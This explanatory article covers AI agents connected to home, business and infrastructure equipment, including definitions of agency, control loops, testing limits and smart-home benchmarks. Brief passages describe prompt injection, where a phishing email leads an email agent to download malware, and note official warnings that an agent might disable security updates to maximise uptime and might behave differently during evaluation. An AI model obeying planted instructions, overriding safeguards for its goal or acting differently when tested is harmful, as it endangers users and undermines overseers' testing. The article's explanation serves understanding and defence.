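# AI agents in homes, businesses and infrastructure, and the Internet of Agents

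## From connected devices to AI agents

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal, without a person specifying each step. Specialists disagree about the exact boundary, but a common example is a program that answers a customer's complaint by looking up the order, issuing a refund and writing the letter. Developers and researchers are now also connecting agents to equipment such as thermostats, door locks, telephone networks, pumps and production lines. An embedded agent is one with standing access to the equipment or systems of a home, a business or a public service. Most of that equipment already runs automatically, using programs people wrote in advance, so an agent either replaces older automation or runs on top of it.

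### Sensors, controllers and rules

A sensor measures a physical property, such as temperature, sound or the presence of a person, and turns it into data. An actuator, such as a valve, switch or motor, turns a signal into a physical change. A controller compares the sensor's measurement with a target value (the set point) and calculates what signal to send to the actuator. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this control loop and gives an example from building automation. When the temperature in a room drifts outside the set points, a building controller signals a unit in the ventilation system to raise or lower the airflow until the temperature is back within them.

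The Internet of Things (IoT) is a loose term for sensors and actuators with network connections. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the subject state that no definition of the IoT is widely accepted. Under the more widely accepted definition of a single device, which the US Congress adopted in a 2020 law, an IoT device has at least one sensor or actuator for interacting with the physical world and at least one network interface, such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The maker or owner of an ordinary IoT device also fixes its responses in advance, a feature that the definition leaves out.

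A connected device usually comes with other products or services, such as a hub in the house, a phone app or a cloud service, which is software on remote computers that stores and processes the device's data. A motion sensor in a hallway may therefore send its reading to a distant data centre, where software applies a rule and sends a command back to a lamp two metres from the sensor.

Voas (2016), in *Networks of ‘Things’*, a NIST publication that breaks such systems into five building blocks, names the deciding part the "decision trigger": a conditional expression that sets off an action. Nextgov's *NIST Tries to Define ‘Internet of Things’* (2016) describes one of the institute's examples, a light that goes off in an empty room. A sensor detects motion or the lack of it, a communications channel carries the data to software that condenses the readings, and the decision trigger turns off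 the light. Here is a rule of that kind in full, with a waiting time added:

> When the motion sensor in the study has reported no movement for 15 minutes, if the study lamp is on, then switch the study lamp off.

Because nothing else is involved, anyone can read the rule and work out what will happen, including that someone who reads without moving for 15 minutes will always be left in the dark. Engineers who write access rules for buildings already have tools that check hundreds of rules for gaps and contradictions, and Voas suggests adapting those tools to connected devices. He also allows for triggers that make predictions or adapt to changes in their surroundings, so programmed automation (software that carries out rules or workflows written in advance) need not be crude.

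### Office computers and operational technology

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical processes, such as those in power stations, waterworks and factories. Office information technology (IT) handles data. An office block contains both, since NIST counts the systems that run heating, lift access doors and fire alarms as OT. NIST's comparison of the two shows that they require different practices.

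| | Office IT | Operational technology |
|---|---|---|
| Order of priorities | Confidentiality, integrity, availability | Safety, availability, integrity, confidentiality |
| Restarting a system | Acceptable | Sometimes unacceptable, because the process has to keep running |
| Changing the software | Prompt and often automatic | Thorough testing and gradual roll-out, with outages planned days or weeks ahead |
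| Life of a component | 3 to 5 years | 10 to 15 years |

OT systems can last more than 20 years, some on hardware and software that the vendor no longer supports. An agent in a waterworks would therefore send commands to equipment that wasn't designed for AI agents. Trial and error guided by error messages is a reasonable way to work on a spreadsheet but a poor way to control a chemical process. Critical processes may also have a safety function, a mechanism meant to bring equipment to a safe state when a dangerous condition arises.

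### Language models, tool calls and prompt injection

Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text that can interpret instructions and produce text or code. Because an LLM outputs only text, it cannot switch a device on or off by itself, but it can request actions through tool calls. A developer gives the model a list of functions with short descriptions, and the model can then produce a structured request such as `set_temperature(room="living room", celsius=23)`. Ordinary software around the model reads the request, carries it out if the agent has permission, and returns the result to the model as text.

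*Agentic IoT* (Sevinç, Türkoğlu and Kök, 2026), a survey of agents in connected equipment, lists database queries, forecasts, simulation runs and device commands among the things an agent can call. It notes that some of these calls have physical effects, unlike the calls of purely digital agents. In its proposed architecture, a safety module checks every call against operating limits before the call runs.

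Unlike a light switch, a tool-using model can also be manipulated through the text it reads. An LLM receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The attacker does not need a stolen password. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance written in 2026 by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a phishing email whose text induces an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Such text can also reach an agent through web searches and other outside sources.

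### The agent's loop

An agent runs its model in a loop. The surrounding software gathers the information the model needs, runs the model, carries out the tool call it returns, and runs the model again with the result. The loop ends when the goal is met or the attempt reaches a limit on time or cost.

In the observing step, the agent collects sensor readings, device states, messages and the user's request. In the interpreting step, it works out what is happening and what that means for the goal. Sevinç and colleagues contrast interpreting with a threshold rule, because the model can weigh several pieces of evidence together. In the planning step, the agent breaks the goal into smaller tasks and picks a tool for each. It then calls the first tool and reads the result, which may be a confirmation, a new measurement or an error. If the result does not fit the plan, the model revises the plan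 and repeats the loop.

The last step is storing what the agent learned. The software around the model writes a note into a memory and includes the relevant notes in the model's input next time, usually without changing the model itself. Short-term memory holds the state of the current task, while long-term memory might hold past faults and how someone fixed them. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) presents a research system of this kind, IoTGPT, which splits a resident's request into smaller tasks and draws on a task memory when it generates device commands.

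Much of this is older than language models. In 2001 IBM warned of a looming "software complexity crisis" because companies were running systems that even skilled staff could barely install and tune. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) set out the company's answer, autonomic computing, named after the part of the nervous system that regulates heart rate without conscious effort. Each server, database or printer would have an "autonomic manager" that monitors it, analyses the readings, plans changes and carries them out, using a shared store of knowledge at every step. Administrators would supply policies that state what they want, but not how to achieve it.

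Their example is an accounting system that installs an upgrade of five software modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system goes back to the old version. A diagnostic component then examines log files and the dependencies between modules, infers which of the three caused the problem, and sends a report to a human developer, who repairs the module.

The two loops match closely. Monitoring corresponds to observing and to reading results, analysis to interpretation, execution to the tool call, and the knowledge store to the agent's memory. They differ in where the analysis and the plan come from. Kephart and Chess expected programmers to express policies as rules or as utility functions (formulas that score outcomes) and to map them onto lower-level actions with special tools. An LLM agent can start from a sentence in ordinary language and draft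 its own steps, even for a combination of devices that nobody prepared it for. This means nobody can list its possible plans in advance. Kephart and Chess expected even their simpler managers to be hard to test, because designers could not anticipate every environment they would run in. They suggested trying new ones alongside established components that people trusted.

### One pass through the loop: a warm room with an open window

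Suppose a resident asks her home agent on a July afternoon to cool the living room to 23 degrees without a large electricity bill. The agent requests readings. It is 27 degrees indoors and 31 outdoors, the air conditioner has been running at full power for 40 minutes, and a contact sensor shows that the window is open.

An ordinary thermostat rule would do nothing more at this point. Its condition (temperature above 23 degrees) is true and its action (cooling on) is already in force, so the machine runs until evening. A careful installer might have added a second rule that turns off the cooling whenever the window is open. That saves electricity, but the room stays at 27 degrees and nobody is told why.

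The agent's model can infer from the combined readings that hot air is coming in about as fast as the air conditioner can cool it. The window has no motor, so the agent plans to pause the cooling, ask the resident to close the window, and resume once the contact sensor shows it is shut. The agent makes the two tool calls, and the air conditioner confirms that it is off, but ten minutes later the resident has not replied and the room has reached 27.5 degrees. The model revises the plan in response. The agent lowers the blind on the sunny side, which needs no human help, and messages the other resident, who is at home and shuts the window. Cooling resumes, and when the room reaches 23 degrees, the agent stores a note to check that window first on hot afternoons.

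In principle, a programmer could have written rules for all of this, including the opposite case, in which the air outside is cooler than the room and the open window is the cheapest way to cool it. But rules cover only the situations their author foresaw. The agent can also go wrong in ways the thermostat cannot. Perhaps the resident opened the window to clear paint fumes, which no sensor in the house measures, and the agent has now persuaded her household to close it. An engineer can find the thermostat's fault by reading the rule, whereas the agent may act differently the next time it receives the same readings.

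Speed also limits what LLM agents can control, because each turn requires a run of the model, which often takes seconds. That delay is acceptable in a home, but industrial control loops have cycle times between milliseconds and minutes, according to NIST. NIST also describes nested loops, in which one loop supplies the set point for another. An LLM agent fits most easily in the outer loop, where it chooses the set point and a conventional controller maintains it. Sevinç and colleagues envisage a similar division, with small models on devices reacting in milliseconds and large models in the cloud taking minutes or hours to plan for the whole system.

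### From software agents to LLM agents

In the 1990s, computer scientists were building "software agents", programs that ran continuously on behalf of a user or another program, for instance to monitor a computer network. Engineers connected some of them to sensors and actuators in industrial control. Most early agents followed simple if-then logic, and even then the field had no settled definition of the term. Kephart and Chess later treated their self-managing components as agents because both act on their own initiative and pursue goals.

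The IoT then spread sensors and actuators through homes and workplaces, with rules controlling what the devices did. *PEC-Home* (2026), a paper on how smart homes can interpret abbreviated commands, traces rule-based home automation back to iCAP, a 2006 system that let residents create rules for their own devices, and to 2014 work on trigger-action programming. Researchers later trained separate machine learning models for tasks such as detecting falls by elderly people, predicting what members of a household would do next, and reducing a home's power consumption.

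Sevinç and colleagues use the common label AIoT ("artificial intelligence of things") for this stage. They argue that such models cope badly with changing conditions because their training ends before they are deployed. Most LLMs also finish training before deployment, but an LLM agent receives new text at every turn, from sensors, manuals and its own notes, and its model is general enough to use that text.

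In 2023 OpenAI gave developers a standard way to have its models issue tool calls, and in late 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to outside tools and data. Proposals for an "Internet of Agents", in which agents with different makers and owners find and commission one another, build on this ability to use tools. Devices from the earlier stages remain in use, and one house can contain a lamp on a timer, a fall detector with its own trained model, and an agent that has access to both.

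### Where agents are in use in late 2026

Official documents give only a rough picture. In joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies write that agentic AI systems "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors" and support mission-critical capabilities. They give no count and name no operator in that statement. They also advise organisations to use these systems only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. If their description is accurate, some operators already exceed those limits.

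The agents that public bodies have announced do mostly clerical work. The city of Kyle in Texas put one on its non-emergency service line in March 2025. That November, the US Internal Revenue Service announced agents for its lawyers, its appeals office and its taxpayer advocates, and in December the Food and Drug Administration offered its staff AI agents for tasks such as managing meetings and reviewing products before they reach the market. The guidance's hypothetical scenarios also come from office IT, and involve procurement approvals, customer support tickets and software updates.

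The evidence on homes concerns what agents could do. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) lists tasks that agents might do for people who run open-source home automation software, such as adjusting heat pumps, analysing electricity use and tracing a faulty automation, but it does not report how many households use agents. For connected equipment in general, Sevinç and colleagues find that most existing systems that use AI still rely on models built for a single task, such as spotting anomalies or predicting when a machine will need maintenance.

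## What makes a system an agent rather than a programmed device

Some definitions of "agent" are so broad that a wall thermostat qualifies. Others require a system to run on an AI model and make long-term plans. The choice of definition affects how engineers test the system. They can check a device with fixed responses by going through them, but this method fails on a system that works out its own responses.

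### Definitions, from broad to narrow

*Intelligent Agents*, a textbook chapter by Russell and Norvig (1995), gives the broadest definition of an agent, as anything that one can view as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them. Their examples include a medical diagnosis program, a robot that sorts parts into bins, and a refinery controller that reads temperatures and pressures and adjusts valves. Even a clock qualifies, as a degenerate agent that perceives nothing but still usually does the right thing. They made the definition broad deliberately, because they wanted it to be "a tool for analyzing systems" and did not expect it to divide the world into agents and everything else.

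Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab added conditions the same year in *Artificial life meets entertainment*. Her autonomous agents inhabit a complex, dynamic environment, sense and act in it by themselves, and thereby achieve the goals their designers set. A clock doesn't qualify because it senses nothing. A thermostat is harder to classify because it has a goal, but a hallway may not count as a complex environment.

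Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reviewed ten definitions, including Maes's, and suspected that each had grown out of the examples its author had in mind. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, in a way that affects what it will sense later. A payroll program does not qualify because its output does not normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then waits to be called again. A thermostat qualifies, since the heat it switches on changes the temperature it measures next. They concede that their class of agents is too large to be useful without further conditions. One condition they suggest is flexibility, meaning that the actions are not scripted, which is close to what people now mean by an AI agent.

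Russell and Norvig's textbook also ranks agent designs by generality, and a heating system can illustrate each step. A simple reflex agent switches on the boiler below 20 degrees. A reflex agent with state also keeps track of things it cannot currently observe, such as a window opened an hour ago. A goal-based agent that has to reach 20 degrees by seven o'clock works out when to start, and a utility-based agent weighs warmth against the gas bill. A designer can add learning to any of these types, so it is not a further step. Even a reflex thermostat that does no planning can learn by adjusting its own threshold, and planning does not require learning, since a fixed program can do it.

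In their 2026 guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies instead start with the technology. They describe agentic systems as relying on an AI model to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and act, which excludes ordinary thermostats. They also list four features that distinguish agents from ordinary LLM systems such as chatbots: accomplishing underspecified objectives, acting autonomously, pursuing goals and creating long-term plans. This list is less useful for separating agents from older automation. A thermostat also acts without supervision and pursues a goal, although an objective such as "keep this room at 21 degrees" is fully specified. An instruction to maximise a computer system's uptime is underspecified, and the agencies warn that an agent might respond to it by disabling security updates to avoid reboots.

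"Autonomy" has two meanings in this literature. The agencies call a system autonomous if it runs without continuous human intervention, as a thermostat does. Russell and Norvig use a stricter definition, in which a system is autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. By this definition a thermostat has no autonomy, because its maker built in every response. They compare such systems to a dung beetle carrying a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away, the beetle carries on and goes through the motions of plugging the nest without it. Similarly, a thermostat will keep cooling a room even when a window is open.

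*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives a system four separate grades from 0 to 5 instead of classifying it as an agent or not. The grades cover autonomy, efficacy (how much the system can change its environment), goal complexity and generality (the range of tasks it can do). The efficacy grade depends on how much control the system has and whether its environment is simulated, physical or "mediated", meaning that the system affects the outside world only through people.

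| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These are older language models, but the table shows why a single score would mislead, because the car outranks Claude 3.5 Sonnet on autonomy and efficacy but falls below it on generality. Oddly, a thermostat's minor control over a physical environment earns it a 3 for efficacy under their matrix, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the matrix as a heuristic whose weightings may need adjusting. They also point out that a model's profile can vary hugely with its tools and surroundings, so a grade applies more to a particular installation than to the product in general.

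### Fixed rules and policies

A simple programmed device calculates its action from the present reading:

> action = f(sensor reading)

An agent follows what AI researchers call a policy, which has more inputs:

> action = π(goal, history, context)

The goal is what the user asked for. The history is the sequence of readings and actions so far, and the context is whatever else the model receives, such as electricity prices, a manual or notes from memory. In the warm room described earlier, the rule returns "cooling on" whether or not the window is open, while the policy's output can depend on whether it is open and why.

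Extra inputs alone do not make a system an agent. Russell and Norvig observe that an agent's behaviour depends only on what it has perceived so far, so in principle a table could list one action for every possible sequence of perceptions. If the system uses randomness, as LLMs usually do when they pick words, the table needs probabilities. A policy is therefore still a mathematical function, though its table is often impossibly large. For a chess program, Russell and Norvig estimate about 35<sup>100</sup> entries, a number with 155 digits.

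A large table of inputs and responses is not a problem when a short statement specifies every entry. Russell and Norvig give the example of a calculator's square-root function. Nobody could list all its answers, but anyone can check one by multiplying it by itself and comparing the result with the original number. An LLM agent's table is also too large to write out, but no short statement specifies the right response to a request such as "make the house comfortable for my father". The table's entries come largely from training.

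### Three tests

The definitions and the comparison of rules with policies suggest three questions about any installed system:

- The author test: who chose the response to this situation?
- The listing test: can someone list the possible responses beforehand, or state a short rule that covers them all?
- The change test: does the behaviour change without a new release of the software?

Russell and Norvig use a clock to show why it matters who decided a system's behaviour. Suppose the manufacturer knew that the owner would fly from California to Australia on a certain date and programmed the clock to adjust itself then. The clock would show the right time, but Russell and Norvig would credit the intelligence to its designer. Shavit and colleagues apply the same idea in a 2023 definition, one of seven that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare. Under this definition, nobody has specified an agentic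 system's behaviour in advance.

The author test matters most for deciding whether a system is an agent. The listing test determines how engineers can check the system, and the change test determines how long the results remain valid. The three tests can give different answers for the same system, as six cases show.

| System | Who chose the response? | Can someone list the responses? | Does behaviour change without a release? |
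|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Maker and owner | Yes | No |
| Learning thermostat | Maker chose the method; residents' habits supply the settings | Yes | Yes |
| Trigger-action rule | Owner | Yes | No |
| Learned cooling controller | Nobody in particular; the response comes from training | The settings, but not which readings lead to each | Only if it keeps learning |
| LLM that drafts rules for approval | The model proposes, a person decides | Yes, once the person approves the rule | No |
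| Scheduled script that calls an LLM | Depends on what the script does with the output | Depends on the same thing | Yes, if the vendor changes the model |

A system can produce surprising results without being an agent. The thermostat and the trigger-action rule are programmed devices by every test, but several rules together can produce results that none of the people who wrote them wanted. If one rule opens the blinds at sunrise and another closes them whenever the room gets bright, the blinds may open and close all morning.

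A learning thermostat records when residents turn the heating up or down and builds a weekly schedule from that. Suppose it can set each hour of the week to any temperature from 10 to 30 degrees, in half-degree steps. There are far too many possible schedules to list, but the maker knows every option for every hour. The thermostat has some autonomy in Russell and Norvig's strict sense, because its behaviour depends partly on what it learns from the household. But it makes only one type of decision, by a method its maker chose, so "programmed device with learned settings" describes it better than "agent".

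In a large building, a trained model might use hundreds of readings to set the fans and pumps so that they use as little electricity as possible. No engineer specified what it should do on, say, a humid afternoon with two pumps out of service. The model is an AI agent if it sends its settings directly to the equipment, but an adviser if it only recommends them to an operator. Even as an agent it is narrow, since it cannot process language. Most anomaly detectors and maintenance predictors are not agents, because they raise an alert and leave the action to a person.

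When an LLM only drafts rules, a resident might type "don't let the hall light wake the baby", read the rule the model proposes, and approve it. The equipment then follows that fixed rule. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's terms, the model works in a mediated environment, because its output reaches the equipment only through a human decision. This classification applies only if the resident actually decides. A resident who accepts forty drafts without reading them has in effect let the model choose how the equipment responds, although a checker can still examine every rule.

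In 1996, Franklin and Graesser asked about an early kind of scheduled script, a payroll program that calls itself on a certain day of the month. A modern script might send the day's energy readings to an LLM at two o'clock every night. If the script emails the model's summary to the owner, it is programmed automation with a writing step. If the script has the model pick "eco", "normal" or "off" and sets the boiler to match, the model chooses an action, but from a list that anyone can check. If the script gives the model tool calls for the heating, blinds and locks and lets it continue until it has met a goal, an agent runs in the house for a few minutes each night. The timer does not affect whether the system is an agent. The Australian agencies treat such starting conditions, which they call triggers, as an ordinary part of an agent's design.

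### Whether agents differ in kind from IoT devices

Morabito and Tatipamula (2026), in *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, make a stronger claim than the tests support. They argue that drones, robots, vehicles and medical devices that perceive, reason and act are a new class of networked entity and not just another category of connected device. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. IoT devices mostly sense and report. Software in a distant cloud does the reasoning, and action comes late or not at all.
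2. Physical AI agents have autonomy. They reason over goals and constraints and act without waiting for central control.
3. They have integration. Sensing, communication, learning and control form one closed loop, whereas the IoT kept sensing, networking and intelligence in loosely coupled stages.
4. They have collaboration. They coordinate and negotiate with one another, whereas IoT devices exchanged data with clouds.
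5. A network of such entities needs things that a network of sensors does not, including accountable identities and rules for delegated authority.
6. The change is therefore one of kind, and the Internet's architecture has to change with it.

The first step rests on a history of the IoT's failures. Morabito and Tatipamula write that fire detection systems could detect smoke but not respond to it, and that many projects never got beyond dashboards and alerts. Devices that owners were supposed to install and forget needed regular maintenance. Every vendor shipped its own software, so connecting products cost more than installing them. Some devices had built-in passwords and software that nobody could patch, and the Mirai botnet used insecure cameras and video recorders to attack other systems. In other cases, certificates expired or updates failed, and owners abandoned the devices. Morabito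 and Tatipamula blame timing more than vision, since low-power AI chips did not yet exist and computing near the device was still new. They give no figures on how many deployments failed.

Many IoT devices, however, already act. A smart lock or connected thermostat exists to do something, and an actuator is enough for a device to meet the definition of an IoT device in US law. Morabito and Tatipamula allow for this when they write that "most" IoT devices were passive sensors and that action was late "when it existed at all", but a generalisation about most devices can't establish a difference in kind between IoT devices and agents. One of the agents they showcase, an insulin pump that adjusts its dose from glucose readings, also has predecessors that run on conventional control algorithms.

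The three properties also come in degrees, and two of them, integration and collaboration, do not properly separate agents from programmed devices. Integration depends largely on where the computing happens. A home agent whose LLM runs in a remote data centre lacks it, even if the agent plans every step itself, while a cheap thermostat that measures and switches on the spot comes closer to having it. Collaboration is not required of an agent, which can work alone in a flat, and two lamps do not become agents by exchanging on and off messages. The third property is autonomy, which Morabito and Tatipamula themselves call the defining one, and which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide into six grades.

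Morabito and Tatipamula's summary table is also weak because it compares the IoT's actual record with a plan for agents. It lists fragmented ecosystems and retrofitted security for the IoT, and an "open, interoperable fabric" and "security by design" for agents. Nobody has yet built the agent system it describes, and elsewhere in the paper they complain that corporate platforms are already driving a rapid spread of agent protocols. Tatipamula is an executive at Ericsson, which sells network equipment, and the paper gives the network an active part in controlling the agents. That interest is a reason to want evidence from outside the industry, though it does not refute the argument.

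Broad definitions also fail to protect buyers from misleading marketing. A vendor can rename an old workflow product "agent" without changing its code, and by Russell and Norvig's standard the product was an agent all along. "Perceive, reason and act" isn't much better, because a salesperson can describe a threshold rule as reasoning. A buyer can learn more by asking for an example of a situation for which nobody wrote the response, and a record of what the system did. If the vendor offers a complete list of responses instead, the product is ordinary automation, which may well be what the buyer needs. The Australian agencies recommend that organisations consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes, because these may carry less risk than an agent.

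A weaker version of the claim holds despite these objections. Each input added to a policy is a small change, but eventually nobody can list all the responses, and engineers have to check the system with different methods.

### What engineers can check before installation

A home with 20 devices, each either on or off, has 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, joint states. If the home runs on 30 rules, a checking program can test each rule's condition in every state with about 31 million evaluations, which an ordinary computer can easily handle. The program looks for states in which two rules send opposite commands to one device. For example, one rule might turn the heating off when a window is open while another turns it on when someone comes home. The program can also follow the rules from state to state to find loops, like the one with the blinds, or to check whether the front door could ever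 be unlocked with nobody at home.

If a search of every state finds no conflict, there is none in the model of the house. A jammed lock or a dead sensor can still cause trouble, because the model leaves them out. Each additional on/off device doubles the number of states to search, so 40 devices have about 1.1 trillion. Checking programs can often check many states together, such as all those in which the window is open.

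An LLM agent controlling the same 20 devices still has only 40 single commands, an "on" and an "off" for each device, but it can combine them into about 10 quadrillion sequences of ten commands. The number of possible inputs is far larger, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>80</sup> strings of 20 words. Nearly all of these are nonsense, but there are still far more sensible ones than anyone could test, and any email or web page the agent reads while working adds more text.

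Engineers therefore have to test a sample. If an agent handles 300 varied requests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. For a household that makes 20 requests a day, a rate of 1% would mean a failure every five days. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. These figures assume that the test requests resemble real ones and that the agent behaves the same way in testing and in use. But the Australian agencies say that LLM-based agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. They add that unforeseen behaviour makes it difficult to assess security risks fully before deployment.

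Engineers can still use the exhaustive method on a safety module that refuses certain commands, such as unlocking the front door when nobody is home. If the module is a small fixed program, a checker can search all its states. The result then holds whatever commands the model sends, as long as every command passes through the module and the sensors are right. The module protects only against dangers that somebody thought to forbid, and it can't determine whether turning down the heating is a good idea today.

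### How behaviour changes after installation

An agent's memory is the most visible source of change in its behavior. As agents accumulate notes, two homes that started with identical software can behave differently. The notes can also go out of date. An agent that has learned to check the living-room window first on hot afternoons may keep attributing the heat to an open window after the air conditioner develops a fault. If the memory is ordinary text, the owner can at least read it and delete what is wrong.

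When the maker retrains a model, perhaps on data from many installations, it changes the numbers inside the model that determine its output. Engineers cannot work out the effect on behaviour by reading those numbers, so they have to repeat their tests. If a controller retrains itself on site, each copy gradually becomes a unique version.

An agent's model often runs on a vendor's servers, where the vendor may replace it with a newer one. The same instruction can then lead to a different plan, even if nothing in the house has been updated. The new model may be better on average but worse at the one task that matters to a particular owner. Some vendors let customers stay on a fixed version, which postpones the problem until the vendor retires that version.

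An agent's powers can also grow while its model stays the same. If someone connects the front door lock to an agent that used to control only lamps, the agent's efficacy rises in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's sense, and the earlier tests no longer cover everything it can do.

Ordinary connected devices also change when their makers send out new software or edit rules in the cloud. But the maker can compare two versions of a rule line by line and test mainly what changed. With a new model, finding that one kind of response has changed gives the maker little idea which others have.

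### Short-lived models in long-lived equipment

Morabito and Tatipamula call this problem a lifecycle mismatch. They write that models, prompts and the interfaces to tools evolve within days or weeks, while robots, vehicles and industrial systems stay in service for months, years or even decades. For the faster pace, they cite a 2020 paper on the pace of AI research, which predates LLM agents and is weak support for so precise a claim. But the mismatch would exist even if models changed more slowly. If a vendor replaced its model every six months, a controller with a service life of 15 years would outlast 30 models.

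The owner must then either keep the original model and run old software with known faults, possibly after the vendor has stopped supporting it, or replace the model and test the installation again. In regulated fields, a replacement also means certifying the installation again. Morabito and Tatipamula expect frequent partial upgrades to raise maintenance costs and leave fleets with mixed versions, while replacing hardware early to keep up with AI would require unsustainable investment.

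Morabito and Tatipamula also fear "agentic ossification". An Internet protocol ossifies when so much equipment depends on it that nobody can replace it, even if it has flaws. The same could happen to the ways agents identify themselves, communicate, call models and observe safety limits. If a factory's machines all depend on one vendor's interface, its early design mistakes could last as long as the machines. Morabito and Tatipamula contrast this with QUIC, a protocol for carrying Internet traffic that began at Google and went through years of standardisation and significant redesign before it became a basic part of the Internet.

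They propose standardising a few stable layers, such as identity and communication, and letting models, tools and hardware change independently behind them. They want standards early, before proprietary designs take hold, but they also warn that premature standards can lock in bad ideas just as firmly. Choosing the stable layers means guessing which parts of a young technology will last. Their example of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, shows that even a repeatedly revised standard is hard to change once equipment everywhere depends on it.

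## Smart homes: acting on loosely stated wishes

Someone who says "It's stuffy in here" hasn't named a device or an action, as they would by saying "Switch off the hall light", so the listener has to interpret the wish by working out what the speaker wants and which equipment could help. A family member does this from long experience of the household. An agent can draw on sensor readings, stored notes and whatever its model learned about homes in training.

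### What a wish leaves out

Suppose a resident leaves for work on a winter morning and tells her home agent to "keep the house comfortable and the bill low while I'm out". Taken literally, this is a request for comfort when she won't be there to feel it. She may want the house warm when she gets back, which lets the agent turn the heating down for most of the day, or she may want it warm all day because her father is staying at home.

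| | Missing from the sentence | Where an agent could look |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Who is still at home, and when she will return | Motion sensors, phone locations, her calendar |
| | How fast the house cools and warms up | Past temperature readings |
| | The weather and the hourly price of electricity | A forecast and the supplier's tariff |
| Preferences | What temperature is comfortable, and for whom | Earlier requests, or a question to the residents |
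| | Whether comfort includes fresh air, light or quiet | The same |
| Trade-offs | How much money a warmer room is worth | A question, or a guess from past choices |
| | How likely a cold house may be if she returns early | Usually a guess |

No sensor measures the trade-offs. A designer can write them as a utility function, here a score that the agent tries to keep as low as possible:

> score = electricity cost + *w* × degree-hours of discomfort

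One degree-hour is one person spending an hour in a room that is one degree too cold, and *w* is the price put on it. Suppose the house has cooled to 17 degrees, she likes 21, and the heating adds 2 degrees an hour. If the heating starts when she walks in, she spends two hours in a room that is on average 2 degrees too cold, or 4 degree-hours. If warming the house before she arrives costs an extra 40 cents, it is worth doing whenever *w* is above 10 cents, but she didn't specify *w*. Whether her father is home matters even more. If he is, and he also likes 21, nine hours at 17 degrees add 36 degree-hours, or $3.60 of discomfort at 10 cents each.

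A programmed home would need rules such as these:

> When the last phone leaves the house, set the heating to 17 degrees.
>
> At 16:00 on weekdays, set the heating to 21 degrees.
>
> If a motion sensor detects movement while everyone is out, set the heating to 21 degrees.

Whoever wrote the rules has already filled in the table. The second rule is based on her coming home at six, so it wastes money when she works late. The third heats the house for a father who has no phone, but also for the cat. But she can see these effects by reading the rules.

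The same words can also mean different things in different homes. *AdaHome* (2026), a paper on an assistant that uses small language models inside the home, gives two sets of preferences for "I am leaving the house". Both households want the front door locked, but one wants the lights off and the other wants the vacuum cleaner and air purifier running. Habit makes requests even vaguer. In the dialogues in *PEC-Home*, people shorten their commands over time, until "set the humidifier to auto mode" no longer includes the details that once made it clear.

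Even one person's preferences can conflict. A user may want a room to be both cool and quiet, but strong cooling is noisy. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* notes that its system, IoTGPT, may prioritize cooling when the user cares more about quiet. Participants in its user study spent only about an hour with the system, which is too short to show whether its guesses about preferences improve with longer use.

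### How well language models interpret requests

SAGE, a 2023 research system, was an early attempt to let a language model choose home devices step by step. Its test set had 50 tasks. Later benchmarks are much larger and include requests that an assistant should refuse.

*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 simulated homes with at least 47 devices each, and more than 170,000 instructions phrased by GPT-3.5. Some instructions are faulty because they name a device or function that the home lacks, and the right response is an error message. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly handled 79% of the faulty instructions about a single device but none of those about several devices. With four worked examples in its input, it handled 62% of those about several devices. The hardest instructions mixed valid and faulty parts. The best model on these, o3-mini, succeeded 38% of the time, also with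 worked examples.

An instruction counts as a success only if every command is right, and the mixed instructions involve about six devices on average. The model o3-mini scored 86% on F1, a measure that gives partial credit. If each of six commands independently had an 86% chance of being right, all six would be right about 40% of the time, close to the measured rate. An assistant that seems reliable when controlling one lamp can therefore fail often on a long request.

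*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* reran 250 of the mixed instructions in 2026, and its best model reached an F1 of 90%. The comparable figure from 2025 is 86%, not the 38% success rate, and the rerun has a margin of error of up to 6.2 points, so the improvement may be due to chance. Letting the models act in a loop lowered the scores of five of the six models at least slightly. The paper recommends loops for recovering from faults such as power cuts and contradictory sensors, but it tested this on only 25 cases, and the margins of error are too wide to show which method works better.

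HomeBench treats the home as static. Seo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SimuHome*, simulated rooms in which temperature, humidity, light and air quality change gradually as devices run. They tested 18 models on 600 requests, half of them impossible to fulfil. In an implied wish such as "it feels sticky", the model has to infer that the user wants lower humidity and find a dehumidifier. GPT-5.1 had the best results overall:

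| Request | Success when possible | Success when impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the home | 100% | 94% |
| Implied wish | 80% | 50% |
| Explicit command | 86% | 92% |
| Action at a set time | 60% | 100% |
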